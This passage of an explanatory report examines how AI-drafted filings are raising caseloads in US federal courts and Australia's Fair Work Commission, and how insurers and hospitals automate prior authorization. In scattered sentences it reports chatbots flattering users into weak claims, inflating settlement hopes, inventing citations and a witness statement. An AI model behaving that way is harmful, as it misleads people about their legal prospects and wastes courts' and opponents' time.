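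He then collected 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory" cases. He used three features that researchers associate with AI-generated text, rather than a commercial detector: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. He flagged complaints that scored high on the three combined. Some people wrote like that before 2022, so he subtracted the earlier rate. After ChatGPT's release, the flagged share rose by 13.9 percentage points among freely written complaints and by 4.3 points among those on standard court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

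| Freely written complaints filed after ChatGPT | Flagged as AI-like | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Legal citations per 1,000 words (median) | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Plaintiff's first case in the sample | 79.4% | 70.2% |
| Dismissed, among finished cases | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Ended at the earliest stage, before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among clear judgments for one side | 6.4% | 8.4% |

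The flagged complaints look more professional but do worse. Cohen-Sasson suggests several possible reasons. Federal judges want specific facts that make a claim plausible, and a chatbot is better at supplying citations than at finding out what happened to the plaintiff. Chatbots may also lead people to file weaker cases by flattering them and making complaints easier to draft.

Some of the gap may come from the method. The outcome figures cover only finished cases, without the correction that Shah and Levy made. Flagged complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average. The new cases that have already finished are the ones that ended fast, and early dismissal is one of the fastest endings. The difference in wins is even weaker evidence, because the flagged group had only three wins in 47 judgments. The flag also misclassifies people in both directions, which would tend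 to hide real differences.

Probably the most useful result is that flagged complaints come from first-time plaintiffs more often than other complaints do. If a few serial litigants were using chatbots to file dozens of suits each, flagged complaints should come mostly from people who had sued before. But "first-time" only means that the name had not appeared earlier in this sample, so some of these plaintiffs may have sued before in another kind of case.

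### Debt, politics and the year nothing moved

A response from Georgetown Law argues that financial hardship and politics explain the increase at least as well as AI does. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more low-income borrowers were falling behind. The response points out that people who can't pay a credit card bill get sued and can't afford a lawyer. It also accuses Shah and Levy of concluding that AI is driving the increase. Shah and Levy say they do not identify a causal effect, though their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven".

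The number of self-represented defendants in federal court has fallen, but this is little evidence about people sued by debt collectors, because most debt suits are in state courts. Debtors can also be plaintiffs in federal court, for example when they sue a mortgage company to stop a foreclosure. Lee (2026), in *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain*, reports that lawyers for companies that collect mortgage payments describe a wave of such suits, with invented citations and arguments that courts have long rejected. These plaintiffs may be suing because of their debt and using AI to write the complaint.

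Financial hardship may well have contributed to the rise, but most of the additional self-represented plaintiffs didn't get a waiver of the court's $405 filing fee. The share with a waiver should have risen if hardship were the main cause, but Cohen-Sasson found that it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. The number with a waiver still rose by about 30% because there were so many more plaintiffs overall.

Georgetown Law also points out that self-represented filings began rising in 2021, before ChatGPT, but that rise only brought their share back to its level before the pandemic. In one of the two court databases that Shah and Levy use, which gives higher shares than the other, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021 and 14.1% again in 2022.

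The political explanation is that federal agencies stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation. This fits the growth in civil rights cases, where Cohen-Sasson found that filings by lawyers also increased. But it can't explain the rise in self-represented cases before the new administration took office in January 2025. Their share had already grown from 11.6% to 14.5% by the end of September 2024, more than half of its total increase.

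*AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) is the only study with a comparison group. It compares ordinary civil cases in 89 federal districts with petitions from prisoners, few of whom can use a chatbot. It estimates how much the self-represented share of ordinary cases rose relative to the self-represented share of prisoners' petitions in the same district. Zhang, Esposito and Yang work for a company that makes tests of legal AI, but their court results don't use those tests.

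| Fiscal year | Self-represented share of ordinary cases | Change since 2022, relative to prisoners | Weekly ChatGPT users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 11.6% | – | – |
| 2023 | 11.4% | +0.3 points | 40 million |
| 2024 | 14.5% | +1.5 points | 150 million |
| 2025 | 16.8% | +6.6 points | 490 million |

The comparison rules out changes that affect everybody in a district, such as a new way of recording cases. It does much less to rule out the Georgetown explanations, since credit card debt and consumer protection matter less to people in prison. More than 90% of prisoners already had no lawyer, so their share also had little room to rise. Part of the 6.6 points comes from a fall in the prisoners' share. When Zhang and colleagues adjusted for the two groups' earlier trends, the estimate was 5.7 points. By this measure, most of the increase came in fiscal 2025, so politics could explain more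 of it than the raw share suggests.

The share of cases filed without lawyers didn't rise in fiscal 2023, although ChatGPT was available for ten months of that year. This is evidence against an immediate effect from the launch, but weaker evidence against a delayed one, since people may have needed time to discover what the software could do. The number of self-represented cases grew by roughly a fifth that year, but cases with lawyers grew about as fast, so something other than laypeople using chatbots was probably bringing more cases to court.

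The differences between types of case are better evidence that AI is behind the rise. According to Zhang and colleagues, the share of plaintiffs without a lawyer rose from 26% to 38% in civil rights cases and from 11% to 21% in other statutory cases, where they usually have to write a complaint from scratch. The share fell in Social Security appeals, where representatives with capped fees handle most claims. Filings did not rise in California's small claims courts, which bar lawyers and use a one-page form. If hardship were behind the rise, filings should have increased there too, though California is only one state.

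In the 89 districts, self-represented cases rose from 22,234 in fiscal 2022 to 41,377 in 2025. If they had grown only as fast as cases with lawyers, there would have been about 27,000 in 2025, roughly 14,400 fewer. AI is probably the main reason for the extra cases, given the timing, the types of case and the first-time plaintiffs. But no study has isolated its effect, and Georgetown's explanations could account for a substantial minority of the extra cases.

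### The older automated plaintiff

State courts were handling lawsuits from plaintiffs who automated their filings long before ChatGPT. Debt buyers acquire unpaid accounts as rows in a spreadsheet, and simple software can turn each row into a complaint. The Pew Charitable Trusts estimated in 2020 that debt collection suits had grown from under 1.7 million in 1993 to about 4 million in 2013, or from one in nine civil cases to one in four. The 41,490 self-represented federal cases in 2025 equal about 1% of the 2013 figure.

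Courts mostly let these suits through. Where Pew could find data, more than 70% ended in a default judgment, and fewer than one defendant in ten had a lawyer. Courts could handle the volume because uncontested cases take very little time, as in the four-minute reviews in Los Angeles. A self-represented plaintiff's case takes a federal court much more time, because judges have to read the complaint generously and work out what claim the plaintiff might have, and the defendant usually has a lawyer who will fight it.

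Some courts eventually tightened their rules. In 2014 New York's courts began requiring debt buyers who wanted a default judgment to file sworn statements showing who had owned the debt and that it wasn't too old to sue on. In 2015 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, whose retreat worries Georgetown Law, penalized the two largest debt buyers, Encore Capital and Portfolio Recovery Associates, partly for relying on court documents that employees had signed in bulk without checking.

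AI lets more people file lawsuits in bulk. The National Center for State Courts' *GenAI revolutionizing court filings* shows a chatbot writing a decent petition for a homeowner who paid $25,000 for a bathroom that a contractor never built. It also quotes a warning that "anyone with a chatbot can become a high-volume filer". Georgetown Law considers corporate filers the greater danger because they can apply AI to thousands of existing accounts. New York's sworn statements are a good model for dealing with both groups, since they require plaintiffs to show evidence for each claim, however the complaint was written.

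### What judges and rule-makers have done

Most of the new rules concern disclosure. R Street Institute's *Due Processing* reports that bar associations or court systems in 38 states have adopted policies, rules or guidance on lawyers' use of AI. The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a disclosure on the first page of any filing prepared with AI. New York's state courts discourage such requirements, and a few courts have banned AI altogether. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi decided against a certification rule in 2024.

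A disclosure rule may make people check their citations, and it shows judges which filings to check for invented ones. It won't do much to reduce the number of filings, because a chatbot user can easily add a sentence to the first page.

Federal judges have also long been able to make someone with a history of abusive suits ask permission before filing another. In Minnesota, Judge Patrick Schiltz has issued an order on further filings by one litigant. Orders like this can stop someone who files every week, but they don't prevent a first lawsuit. If about four in five AI-flagged complaints come from first-time plaintiffs, as in Cohen-Sasson's sample, restricting individuals will have little effect on the total.

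The interim guidance that the federal judiciary circulated in July 2025 allows courts to use and test AI tools but warns against delegating decisions to them. This is looser than Shah and Levy suggest. They write that interim guidance from the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI. The Conference's rules committee also published a draft rule on machine-generated evidence in August 2025, but that rule is about what a jury may hear, so it wouldn't affect the number of complaints.

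Shah and Levy go further and suggest letting judges use more AI, sending simple cases to magistrate judges (who assist the main judges), or creating a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. The new court would need an act of Congress.

Courts planning for next year will also have to separate AI from other causes of rising caseloads. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that Chief Magistrate Judge Scott Varholak predicts the court's civil caseload will double in 2026. He expects the increase to come from AI-assisted suits and from petitions by people in immigration detention. A disclosure rule or a better form for civil rights complaints would not address the detention petitions.

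### New claimants or former clients?

The additional plaintiffs could be people who would never have sued without AI, or people who would otherwise have hired a lawyer. The difference should matter to courts because only the first group adds cases to the docket. The second group's cases would have been filed anyway, but they may take judges more time without lawyers.

Shah and Levy note that cases with lawyers haven't declined, which seems to suggest that the added cases without lawyers come from new claimants. But the totals alone can't confirm this. Suppose a court had 100 cases with lawyers and 10 without, and now has 100 and 20. Ten new people may have sued on their own, or ten clients may have dropped their lawyers while ten other people hired one.

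The size of the claims could help show whether people suing without lawyers would otherwise have hired one or not sued at all. In a model by Zhang and colleagues, people handle medium-sized claims themselves, because small ones aren't worth the effort and large ones justify a lawyer. Suppose a lawyer charges $16,000 and wins half the time, while a plaintiff on her own wins one time in five after work she values at $4,000. She will not pursue a claim worth less than $20,000 and will hire the lawyer for one worth more than $40,000. If AI halves her work, she will represent herself for any claim between $10,000 and about $46,700. Without AI, she would not have pursued the claims below $20,000 and would have hired a lawyer for those above $40,000.

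Researchers could therefore check whether self-represented claims have become more common for small sums or for large ones. The amounts in complaints are unreliable because plaintiffs can ask for whatever they like, and many civil rights claims have no obvious dollar value. Settlements would be a better measure, but they are often confidential.

Full names would allow a more direct test. Shah and Levy had only last names, but they are now preparing better records, which could show whether someone who sued alone in 2025 had a lawyer in an earlier case. This test would still miss people suing for the first time, who seem to be the majority.

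A court could add a few optional questions to the form that self-represented plaintiffs already fill in, about whether they tried to find a lawyer, whether a lawyer turned them down, and whether they used a chatbot before or after deciding to sue. Law firms and legal aid offices could report how many people contact them about each type of problem. If inquiries about employment cases fall while self-represented employment suits rise, people are probably replacing lawyers with software.

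The strongest evidence would come from an experiment in which a legal aid office offered a good AI drafting tool to a randomly chosen half of the people it turns away. If 8% of that half later sued without a lawyer, compared with 5% of the others, the tool would have produced three additional lawsuits for every 100 people offered it. Since none of these people had a lawyer, nearly all of the additional lawsuits would be new claims rather than ones a lawyer would otherwise have filed.

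## How Australia's employment tribunal changed its procedures

American federal courts seem to have kept up with their extra self-represented cases so far. Australia's Fair Work Commission has fallen behind on its own, but it has documented unusually well how it has tried to catch up. The totals below come from Dynamic Business for the first two years and from HRD's *Fair Work Commission's 'workload is unsustainable' within current setup* for the third.

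| Financial year (July to June) | Applications | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | just over 30,000 | – |
| 2023–24 | 40,190 | up roughly 30% |
| 2024–25 | 44,075 | up 10% |
| 2025–26 | about 53,000 (estimate) | up about 20% |

The last figure extends the pace of the first ten months to the whole year. It falls within the projection of 50,000 to 55,000 that Dynamic Business reports. It also fits the workload growth of more than 70% in three years that the Commission's president, Justice Adam Hatcher, described in August, after the year had ended (QLS Proctor, *FWC issues Guidance Note on AI use*, 2026).

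In March 2026 the Commission's general manager, Murray Furlong, described the strain in an email that the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations has since released. Staff were processing only 57% of new applications within three working days, against a target of 90%. At the end of January, the Commission's members, who decide its cases, had 1,215 more matters on hand than a year earlier, an increase of 45%. Staff had 1,473 more, an increase of 55%. These figures imply that the total grew from about 5,400 matters to about 8,100.

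QLS Proctor's *Fair Work Commission President reveals 'perfect storm' as AI, funding cuts hit* (2026) reports that the Commission also has to cut its budget by about 11%. The article also reports that Hatcher put the growth in workload at 75%. If the budget had otherwise stayed level, the cut would leave the Commission with about half as much money per case as three years before.

### Why the Commission blames AI

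Hatcher (2026), in *President's statement*, gives two reasons for thinking that AI tools are the main cause. The number of dismissal claims used to follow the labor market but has stopped doing so over the past few years, starting at roughly the time chatbots became popular. The Commission has also found AI-generated language in many of the applications. In a February speech quoted by iTnews, Hatcher called AI "the only reasonable inference". By March he had softened this slightly, writing that it "may reasonably be inferred".

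The softer wording suits the evidence better. AI-generated language shows that applicants use chatbots, but some of them would have applied anyway, as in the American cases. Claims had also moved independently of the labor market before. Commission staff told the department that dismissals over COVID-19 vaccines had caused spikes in 2020–21 and 2022–23. AI is the most obvious explanation for the current divergence, but the divergence doesn't by itself show that AI caused it.

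The timing also fits poorly with a steady AI effect. The largest jump came in 2023–24, when far fewer people used ChatGPT than do now, and growth then slowed to 10% while the number of users roughly tripled. Something else probably contributed to that first jump.

Budget cuts are a poor alternative explanation for the number of claims, since workers who have just lost their jobs don't consider the tribunal's finances when deciding whether to apply. But they are a good explanation for part of the delay, as are the major cases on the Commission's list, including reviews of pay in female-dominated work and of the rules on working from home. These cases take up members' time but add few applications.

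Parliament has also widened the Commission's jurisdiction in recent years, but HFW's *Is ChatGPT the new paid agent* reports Hatcher as saying that the growth is in the traditional types of case. The Commission's figures support him. Between July and September 2025 it received 4,878 unfair dismissal claims, 43% more than its three-year average for that quarter.

More applicants now come without a lawyer or other representative. This is the hardest rival cause to weigh because it may not be separate from chatbot use. Chatbots may have made it possible for people to represent themselves, or lawyers may have become too expensive, leaving people to rely on chatbots.

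### What the Commission's researchers found

In February 2026 the Commission hired Pivot Management Consulting to study how people use AI in its cases. Pivot interviewed 18 people, surveyed 408 applicants and 211 respondents (mostly employers), and held workshops with staff, advice services and small business representatives. The Commission published the work in August, and HRD's *Fair Work Commission sets new rules for AI use in cases* (2026) describes it.

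Roughly 40% of applicants said they had used AI for their case. Of these, some 77% used ChatGPT and around 60% relied on a free version. Commission members saw signs of AI use by at least one side in 50% to 75% of the cases they handled in the six months to March. Hall & Wilcox's *Fair Work Commission responds to surge in AI-generated claims* (2026) adds that conciliators, the staff who help the two sides settle, had noticed some applicants returning from a break with more professional language and sometimes a different position.

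If applications rose from 1,000 to 1,700, for example, and 40% of the 1,700 applicants used AI, there would be 680 AI users. Even if none of them would have applied without it, AI would account for slightly less than the whole increase of 700. For AI to be the principal cause, as Hatcher believes, a little over half of the 680 would have to be people who wouldn't have applied without it. That seems possible but far from certain, since the survey results don't show how many users would have applied anyway.

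The calculation is rough because the 70% growth covers all of the Commission's work, while the survey covers only applicants in dismissal and similar disputes. Some applicants may also have concealed their use of AI, and others may have asked a chatbot whether they had a claim and then written everything themselves. If 60% of applicants actually used AI, it could explain the whole increase even if almost a third of those users would have applied anyway.

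Pivot found that AI has the most influence before a claim is lodged, when people are deciding whether to make one. Chatbots reduce the effort of claiming, raise people's hopes, and redirect some people to a different type of claim. A worker usually needs at least six months' service to claim unfair dismissal. There is no minimum for a general protections claim, which alleges that the employer acted for a forbidden reason, such as discrimination or the worker's use of a workplace right. If someone has worked for only five months, a chatbot can suggest a general protections claim and find something in the person's account that resembles a forbidden reason.

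This is good legal advice for a worwho did suffer discrimination, but for others it produces a claim that nobody would otherwise have thought of. The Commission received 2,120 general protections claims about dismissals between July and September 2025, which was 57% above the three-year average and a steeper rise than for unfair dismissal. It received 2,351 in the following quarter, according to the Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025*, while unfair dismissal claims stayed almost level at 4,841. Redirection would produce this pattern, but other causes could too.

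The Commission's staff may give callers general information but no legal advice. They can't tell a worker that his claim is hopeless, but a chatbot will assess the claim and estimate the compensation for anyone who asks.

Pivot distinguishes "GenAI-assisted" users, who check the output and ask the software to argue against their own case, from "GenAI-dependent" users, who accept fluent answers without checking them. The dependent users were more likely to bring weak claims and expect large settlements. But people who believe whatever a chatbot tells them might also have believed a confident friend, so the weak claims may have as much to do with the users as with the software. The survey also missed everyone who never applied, including anyone who gave up because a chatbot said they were too late to claim.

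### What the Commission changed

The Commission began its reforms with general protections claims about dismissals, one of its fastest-growing types of claim. Hatcher set up a working group of members and staff in July 2025 (QLS Proctor, *Unsustainable increase prompts FWC reform*, 2025) and announced the first reforms that November. The table lists the main changes since then.

| Change | Type of response | Stage reached |
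|---|---|---|
| Longer application form | Insulation | Part of the reforms announced in November 2025 |
| Late claims go to a member first | Adaptation, with some rule redesign | In use by November 2025 |
| Conferences that skip argument on the merits | Adaptation | Members began first; staff ran an eight-week pilot |
| Contact with both sides within 14 days | Adaptation | Pilot, extended to September 2026 |
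| Online-only lodging | Adaptation | 73% online in May 2026 |
| AI checks of workplace agreements | Adaptation | Disclosed as a current use in October 2026 |
| Duty to disclose and verify AI text | Insulation | In force since October 20, 2026 |
| Permission for repeat litigants to file | Insulation | In a bill |
| Decisions on the papers, fewer preliminary hearings | Adaptation | In a bill |

A longer form does little to slow a chatbot, but it may still help if the extra questions ask for particular facts, such as who made the decision and when. In the American civil rights cases, AI-like writing increased much less on standard court forms than in freely written complaints. Staff can also notice a missing fact more quickly when a form has a numbered box for it than when they have to read a long narrative.

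The rule on late claims has had less attention, although it comes closest of the changes to removing the benefit of a weak claim. Applicants have 21 days to apply, a limit the Commission can extend. Late claims now go straight to a member, who may dismiss them on the application alone. The employer may never have to answer, and an employer that avoids the cost of a defense has no reason to offer a settlement.

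### Conferences without the merits

In a general protections case about a dismissal, the Fair Work Commission can't decide who is right unless both sides consent. It holds a private conference instead, and if that fails, it issues a certificate that lets the worker go to court. Under the new model, the person running the conference directs the discussion towards a deal and away from the strength of the claim. The Commission's *GM statement change at the Commission* (2026), which Furlong published in May, justifies this by pointing out that the Commission has no power to decide these disputes.

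Graeme Watson, a former vice president of the Commission, and Kirsty Faichen, a partner at the law firm Mallesons, think the change harms employers. HRD's *Surging Fair Work claims leave employers at a disadvantage* summarizes their argument that conciliators increasingly discourage discussion of the merits and that this pressures employers to settle.

The concern that the new model rewards weak claims is reasonable. When a conciliator let an employer explain why a claim would fail, the worker sometimes learned for the first time that the chatbot's $40,000 estimate was unrealistic. If nobody tells the worker this, he will hold out for more, and the employer's cheapest option is to pay something. Workers with weak claims then do better than before, which may encourage others to file. However, arguing about the merits can take up a whole conference without changing anyone's mind, and the Commission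 could not resolve the argument there anyway. Settlement records could be used to check whether the new model raises payments for weak claims.

Staff conciliators tried the model for eight weeks. In a statement, the General Manager said only that "early indications" suggest it can be an efficient alternative to the usual conference, without giving the number of cases, the settlement rate or the time saved.

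### Contact within 14 days

In another pilot, a small team of dispute resolution officers contacts both sides in suitable general protections cases within 14 days, often before the employer has filed a response. The officers explain the law and try to settle the dispute informally. They hold a conference only if it seems necessary.

Of the changes, this one best fits what Pivot found. A worker who has had only a chatbot's opinion hears from a person who knows how these claims work before he has spent months defending his position. This resembles the help that American disability offices gave applicants before those offices closed. It also shortens the queue, since a case that ends in two weeks doesn't take up a tribunal member's time. But the officers still can't give legal advice, so a worker who insists that the software is right can still pursue the claim.

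The Commission says early results indicate that "many cases can be finalised quickly", and it has extended the pilot to September 2026. Again, it has published no figures to support this impression. The team picked suitable cases, presumably those most likely to settle early anyway, so even a high settlement rate would need to be compared with the rate for similar cases that followed the ordinary route.

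### Online lodging and the Commission's own AI

In May 2026 about 73% of unfair dismissal and general protections dismissal applications came through the Commission's online portal. The Commission plans to withdraw the paper forms and raise the share to about 99%, with exceptions for people who need another method because of a disability or a similar barrier. Online applications save staff from copying details from paper into the case system, which should help with the 57%.

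The portal could also check whether a worker qualifies before he applies. Pivot lists stronger eligibility checks among its longer-term options. A program can compare two dates and warn a worker that he is three days short of six months, as Aldi's former employee was. But if the check covered only unfair dismissal, some of the people it stopped would open the general protections form instead, as chatbots already suggest, and their claims might take the Commission longer to handle.

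The Commission's main AI project deals with enterprise agreements, not dismissals. Employers and workers negotiate these agreements to set pay and conditions for a business, but the agreements take effect only if the Commission approves them. Approvals had started to slow by March 2026. The new Agreement Checklist Assistant picks out key dates, compares clauses with the relevant legal documents, and flags possible problems, such as terms that might leave workers worse off than the legal minimum for their industry. Specialist staff review what it flags and report to a member, who decides whether to approve the agreement.

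The software needs a digital original, so the Commission plans to require a machine-readable copy of every agreement. Agreements are a sensible place to start because they follow a pattern, both sides usually want the same result, and the staff hours saved can go to other work. The worst mistake would be for the software to miss a harmful clause, because staff with less time will naturally look first at the clauses it flags. According to APS AI Tracker's *Fair Work Commission*, the Commission updated its public statement on AI in October to disclose this use, and it still rules out generative AI for decisions under the Fair Work laws.

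Furlong's statement also mentions an AI voice agent that could answer the helpline before a person does. Many callers ask for legal advice or for information that is already on the website. In May the Commission had a first working version but had not decided whether to develop it further.

### The duty to disclose and verify

The Commission published a draft guidance note on AI in March 2026, received 28 submissions, and issued the final version in August. It has applied since October 20. Anyone who uses generative AI to prepare a document for a case must say so in the document and explain how they used it. They must also check that the facts, laws, cases and quotations are real and relevant, and state that they have done so. A witness statement must reflect the witness's own knowledge and words, which would rule out the statement ChatGPT invented for Hatcher.

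A person has to check the output, and Hall & Wilcox point out that the note doesn't let them use another AI tool to do it. Using AI only to correct spelling or grammar doesn't count, but *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026) lists legal research among the common uses that do. Lawyers and other professional representatives must add links to every case they cite. The Commission considered requiring this of everybody, but was concerned that people without representatives might find it difficult, so it only recommends it to them.

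The duty to verify restores some of the effort that AI removed, in proportion to the length of the document. Suppose a chatbot writes a submission in two minutes and cites 12 cases. Opening each case and finding the relevant passage might take ten minutes, or two hours in all. With 30 cases it would take five hours. Someone who obeys the rule therefore has a good reason to file a shorter document, which the Commission's members would also prefer.

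Someone who ignores the guidance note can still complete the declaration in seconds. The Commission can give an unchecked document less weight or disregard it, order the person to pay the other side's costs, or dismiss the case. Knowingly giving the Commission false information is also a crime. These penalties deter people only if someone notices the breach, and while an invented case is easy to detect, an invented conversation with a manager may never be discovered. Lawyers interviewed for *What does the FWC's new AI guidance mean?* (McNamara, 2026) generally welcomed the note but wondered how it would work in practice.

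Severe penalties could also persuade people to hide their use of AI. Pivot found that applicants are more willing to disclose it if they believe nobody will hold it against them. The note therefore states that disclosure won't change how the Commission assesses a document on its merits, as long as the person has met the requirements. Everyone must complete the new section of the forms, whether or not they used AI, so an honest user doesn't stand out by filling it in.

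Commentators disagree about whether these changes will reduce the number of claims. Wolters Kluwer expects the note to help cut the workload. Hall & Wilcox are more doubtful, because the duty applies after a person has decided to claim and Pivot found that AI matters most before then. Their doubt about the number of claims seems justified. The duty is more likely to reduce the work in each claim, by removing false citations that an employer would have to look up.

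The advice the Commission published with the note may do more to prevent weak claims. It includes suggested prompts for people who use a chatbot. A worker who asks for the three best arguments against his claim before he applies may learn of weaknesses that the dependent users in Pivot's study never discovered in theirs. But the advice only helps if he visits the Commission's website before he makes up his mind, and many people will have asked ChatGPT first. Pivot also raises the possibility of a chatbot run by the Commission.

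### The 2026 bill

Some of the changes the Commission wants require an act of Parliament. On June 3, 2026, Amanda Rishworth, the minister for workplace relations, put forward the Building Cooperative Workplaces No. 1 bill. It was still before Parliament when Rose (2026) described it on June 26 in *New laws respond to FWC increased caseload*, so its measures are best read as proposals.

*Drowning in dismissal claims* (Shannon and Rothfield, 2026) explains the main changes proposed in the bill. The Commission now has to hold a hearing or conference in an unfair dismissal case if the parties disagree about the facts. Under the bill, a member could decide from the written documents alone if both sides consented and the member thought this adequate. This would save hearing time, but it would also give more weight to documents just when AI has made them less informative. A member who can't question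 a witness has little chance to find out whether a fluent written account is the witness's own, so members would need to refuse to decide on documents alone whenever a case depends on whom to believe.

The bill would also reverse the effect of a 2020 Federal Court ruling known as *Milford*. Employers sometimes answer a general protections claim by saying that they never dismissed the worker, for example because the worker resigned. Since the ruling, the Commission has had to decide that point, often after hearing evidence, before it can hold a conference. It decided about 1,400 such matters between July 2023 and December 2025, or about 47 a month. Under the bill, the worker would only have to allege a dismissal for the conference to go ahead. Furlong told a Senate committee that this would have "a very significant impact" on efficiency.

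Some of that saving would come at employers' expense. A company that is sure the worker resigned would have to attend a conference where, under the new model, nobody wants to discuss the merits. The cost of attending gives it a reason to pay a settlement. The reform would save the Commission a hearing but might make a weak claim slightly more valuable, whereas the rule on late claims makes weak claims less valuable.

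Under the measure on repeat litigants, a full bench that dismissed a claim as frivolous, vexatious or without reasonable prospects could order the person who made it to get permission before making another claim of a specified kind. The person could object before the order was made, and a senior member could still grant permission. Like the American orders against serial litigants, the measure would not prevent anyone's first claim.

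A smaller change would let staff conciliators issue the certificate needed to go to court when they fail to settle a case. At present, the conciliator writes a report, which a member reads before issuing the certificate. Removing this extra step seems unlikely to harm anyone.

### What an evaluation would need

The Commission could test early contact properly at little extra cost. If its team can't reach every suitable case, it could fairly choose which ones to contact by lottery and use the rest as the comparison group. Suppose 60% of suitable cases normally end without a member's involvement, and early contact raises this to 65%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 1,500 cases in each group. At the late-2025 rate, general protections claims about dismissals would supply those 3,000 cases in just under four months if all were suitable.

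To judge the results, the Commission would need to know how strong the claims were as well as how quickly they settled. If a worker with a strong claim gives up after a discouraging phone call, the case ends quickly and looks like a success. Experienced members could rate the strength of a random sample of applications from both groups, without knowing which group each came from. The ratings would show whether early contact had ended mainly weak claims. Together with the sums paid, they would also show whether conferences that leave out the merits have made weak claims more profitable.

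The disclosure duty is harder to evaluate because it began on the same day for everybody. Staff could check the citations in a random sample of documents from before and after October 20. They could also compare the disclosure rate on the forms with the survey, in which about 40% admitted using AI. If 15% of applicants now disclose it, most users are probably hiding it.

New forms are easier to test now that most people apply online. The Commission planned to review unfair dismissal claims in the second half of 2026 and expected to change its forms as a result. The portal could show the new form to a random half of applicants and record how many in each half gave up. It would also need to record the question at which each person stopped, since people who give up at "explain your legal argument" are probably different from those who give up at "when did your job end?"

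To learn how people decide whether to claim, the Commission would have to study people who haven't yet claimed. It could show its suggested prompts to a random half of the visitors who look up dismissal on its website, then compare how many in each half apply and how strong their claims are. To help settle the argument about the 70%, it could also ask every applicant whether they had already decided to claim when they first asked a chatbot about it.

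## When hospitals and insurers both automate

When a worker sends an AI-drafted claim to the Fair Work Commission, people at the tribunal still do most of the reading. In American health care, hospitals and insurers have both bought software, much of it to handle prior authorization, the approval a doctor must get from an insurer before a treatment so that the insurer will pay for it. Automation on both sides might lead to faster agreement, or each side might create more work for the other.

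### One request, from order to payment

Suppose a 70-year-old woman has back pain and her doctor orders an MRI. Her insurance is a Medicare Advantage plan, which a private company runs and the federal government mostly pays for. The hospital first has to find out whether the plan requires approval for the scan. According to the Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), four major insurers require approval for more than 5,000 procedure codes between them, but all four require it for only 3% of those codes. Software can now look up the rule, copy her symptoms and earlier treatments from her medical record into the form, and draft an explanation of why she needs the scan.

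The insurer's software compares the request with the plan's medical criteria. It can approve clear cases at once and send the rest to a nurse or doctor, sometimes with a summary of the file. Suppose the reviewer denies the scan because the request omits the six weeks of physical therapy the woman has already tried. The hospital can send the missing record, arrange a call between her doctor and one of the insurer's, or appeal. AI can draft the appeal in minutes, and some tools predict which denials the insurer is likely to reverse. If a Medicare Advantage plan upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer.

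After the scan, the hospital translates its work into billing codes. For a doctor's visit, it may use an AI scribe, which listens to the conversation and writes the notes that justify a code. The insurer's software checks the codes, and the insurer may pay the bill, refuse it, or pay for a cheaper code than the hospital billed (downcoding).

The institute cites estimates that each round of a request costs the insurer $40 to $50 and the hospital $20 to $30. If software halves a combined cost of $70 per round to $35, but a request takes three rounds instead of one, the total rises to $105.

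### What insurers have automated

The most detailed survey of insurers is almost two years old. Regulators from 16 states questioned 93 companies between November 2024 and January 2025, and KLRD's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026) reports that 84% used AI or machine learning somewhere in their business. That figure reflects a broad definition, since NAIC's *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (2025) shows that the regulators deliberately counted generalized linear models, a statistical method insurers have used for decades.

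Estimates of how many insurers use AI for prior authorization depend on what is counted. Mello, Trotsyuk and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Responsible AI in Health Insurance Decision-Making* that 37% of the insurers were using AI for prior authorization and 44% for deciding claims. KLRD gives 68% for companies that sell individual policies, but this includes companies that were only exploring the use of AI to approve requests. Far fewer plans, about 8 to 12%, use AI to support denials, according to the National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform*.

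Insurers say that AI doesn't drive denials, and executives from Cigna and UnitedHealth told a House committee the same, according to PYMNTS. Word & Brown's *Insurers Vow To Speed Up Prior Authorizations With AI, New Data Standards* (2025) describes the industry's promise that a clinician will review any denial made on medical grounds, though the value of that promise depends on what the clinician does in the review.

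In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program called PXDX compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of tests that Cigna accepted for it, and doctors signed the refusals for mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that PXDX was simple sorting software, not AI, and that the reviews came after patients had received care. A refusal could still leave a patient with the bill. In March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of a class action over the reviews proceed.

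In October 2024, the majority staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations reported that UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for post-acute care (nursing or rehabilitation after a hospital stay) had risen from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022, while the company was automating its reviews. The timing suggests a link, but many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, so the 2020 rate may have been unusually low. The staff recommended that Medicare collect denial figures for each type of service. Medicare has since announced a voluntary pilot, and KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the administration intends to require more detailed reporting from the 2027 plan year.

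Patients and the families of patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict to deny post-acute care. The program estimates how long a patient will need nursing care by comparing her with earlier patients. A judge later dismissed several claims because federal law overrides them. But he let the contract claims proceed because UnitedHealth's policy documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

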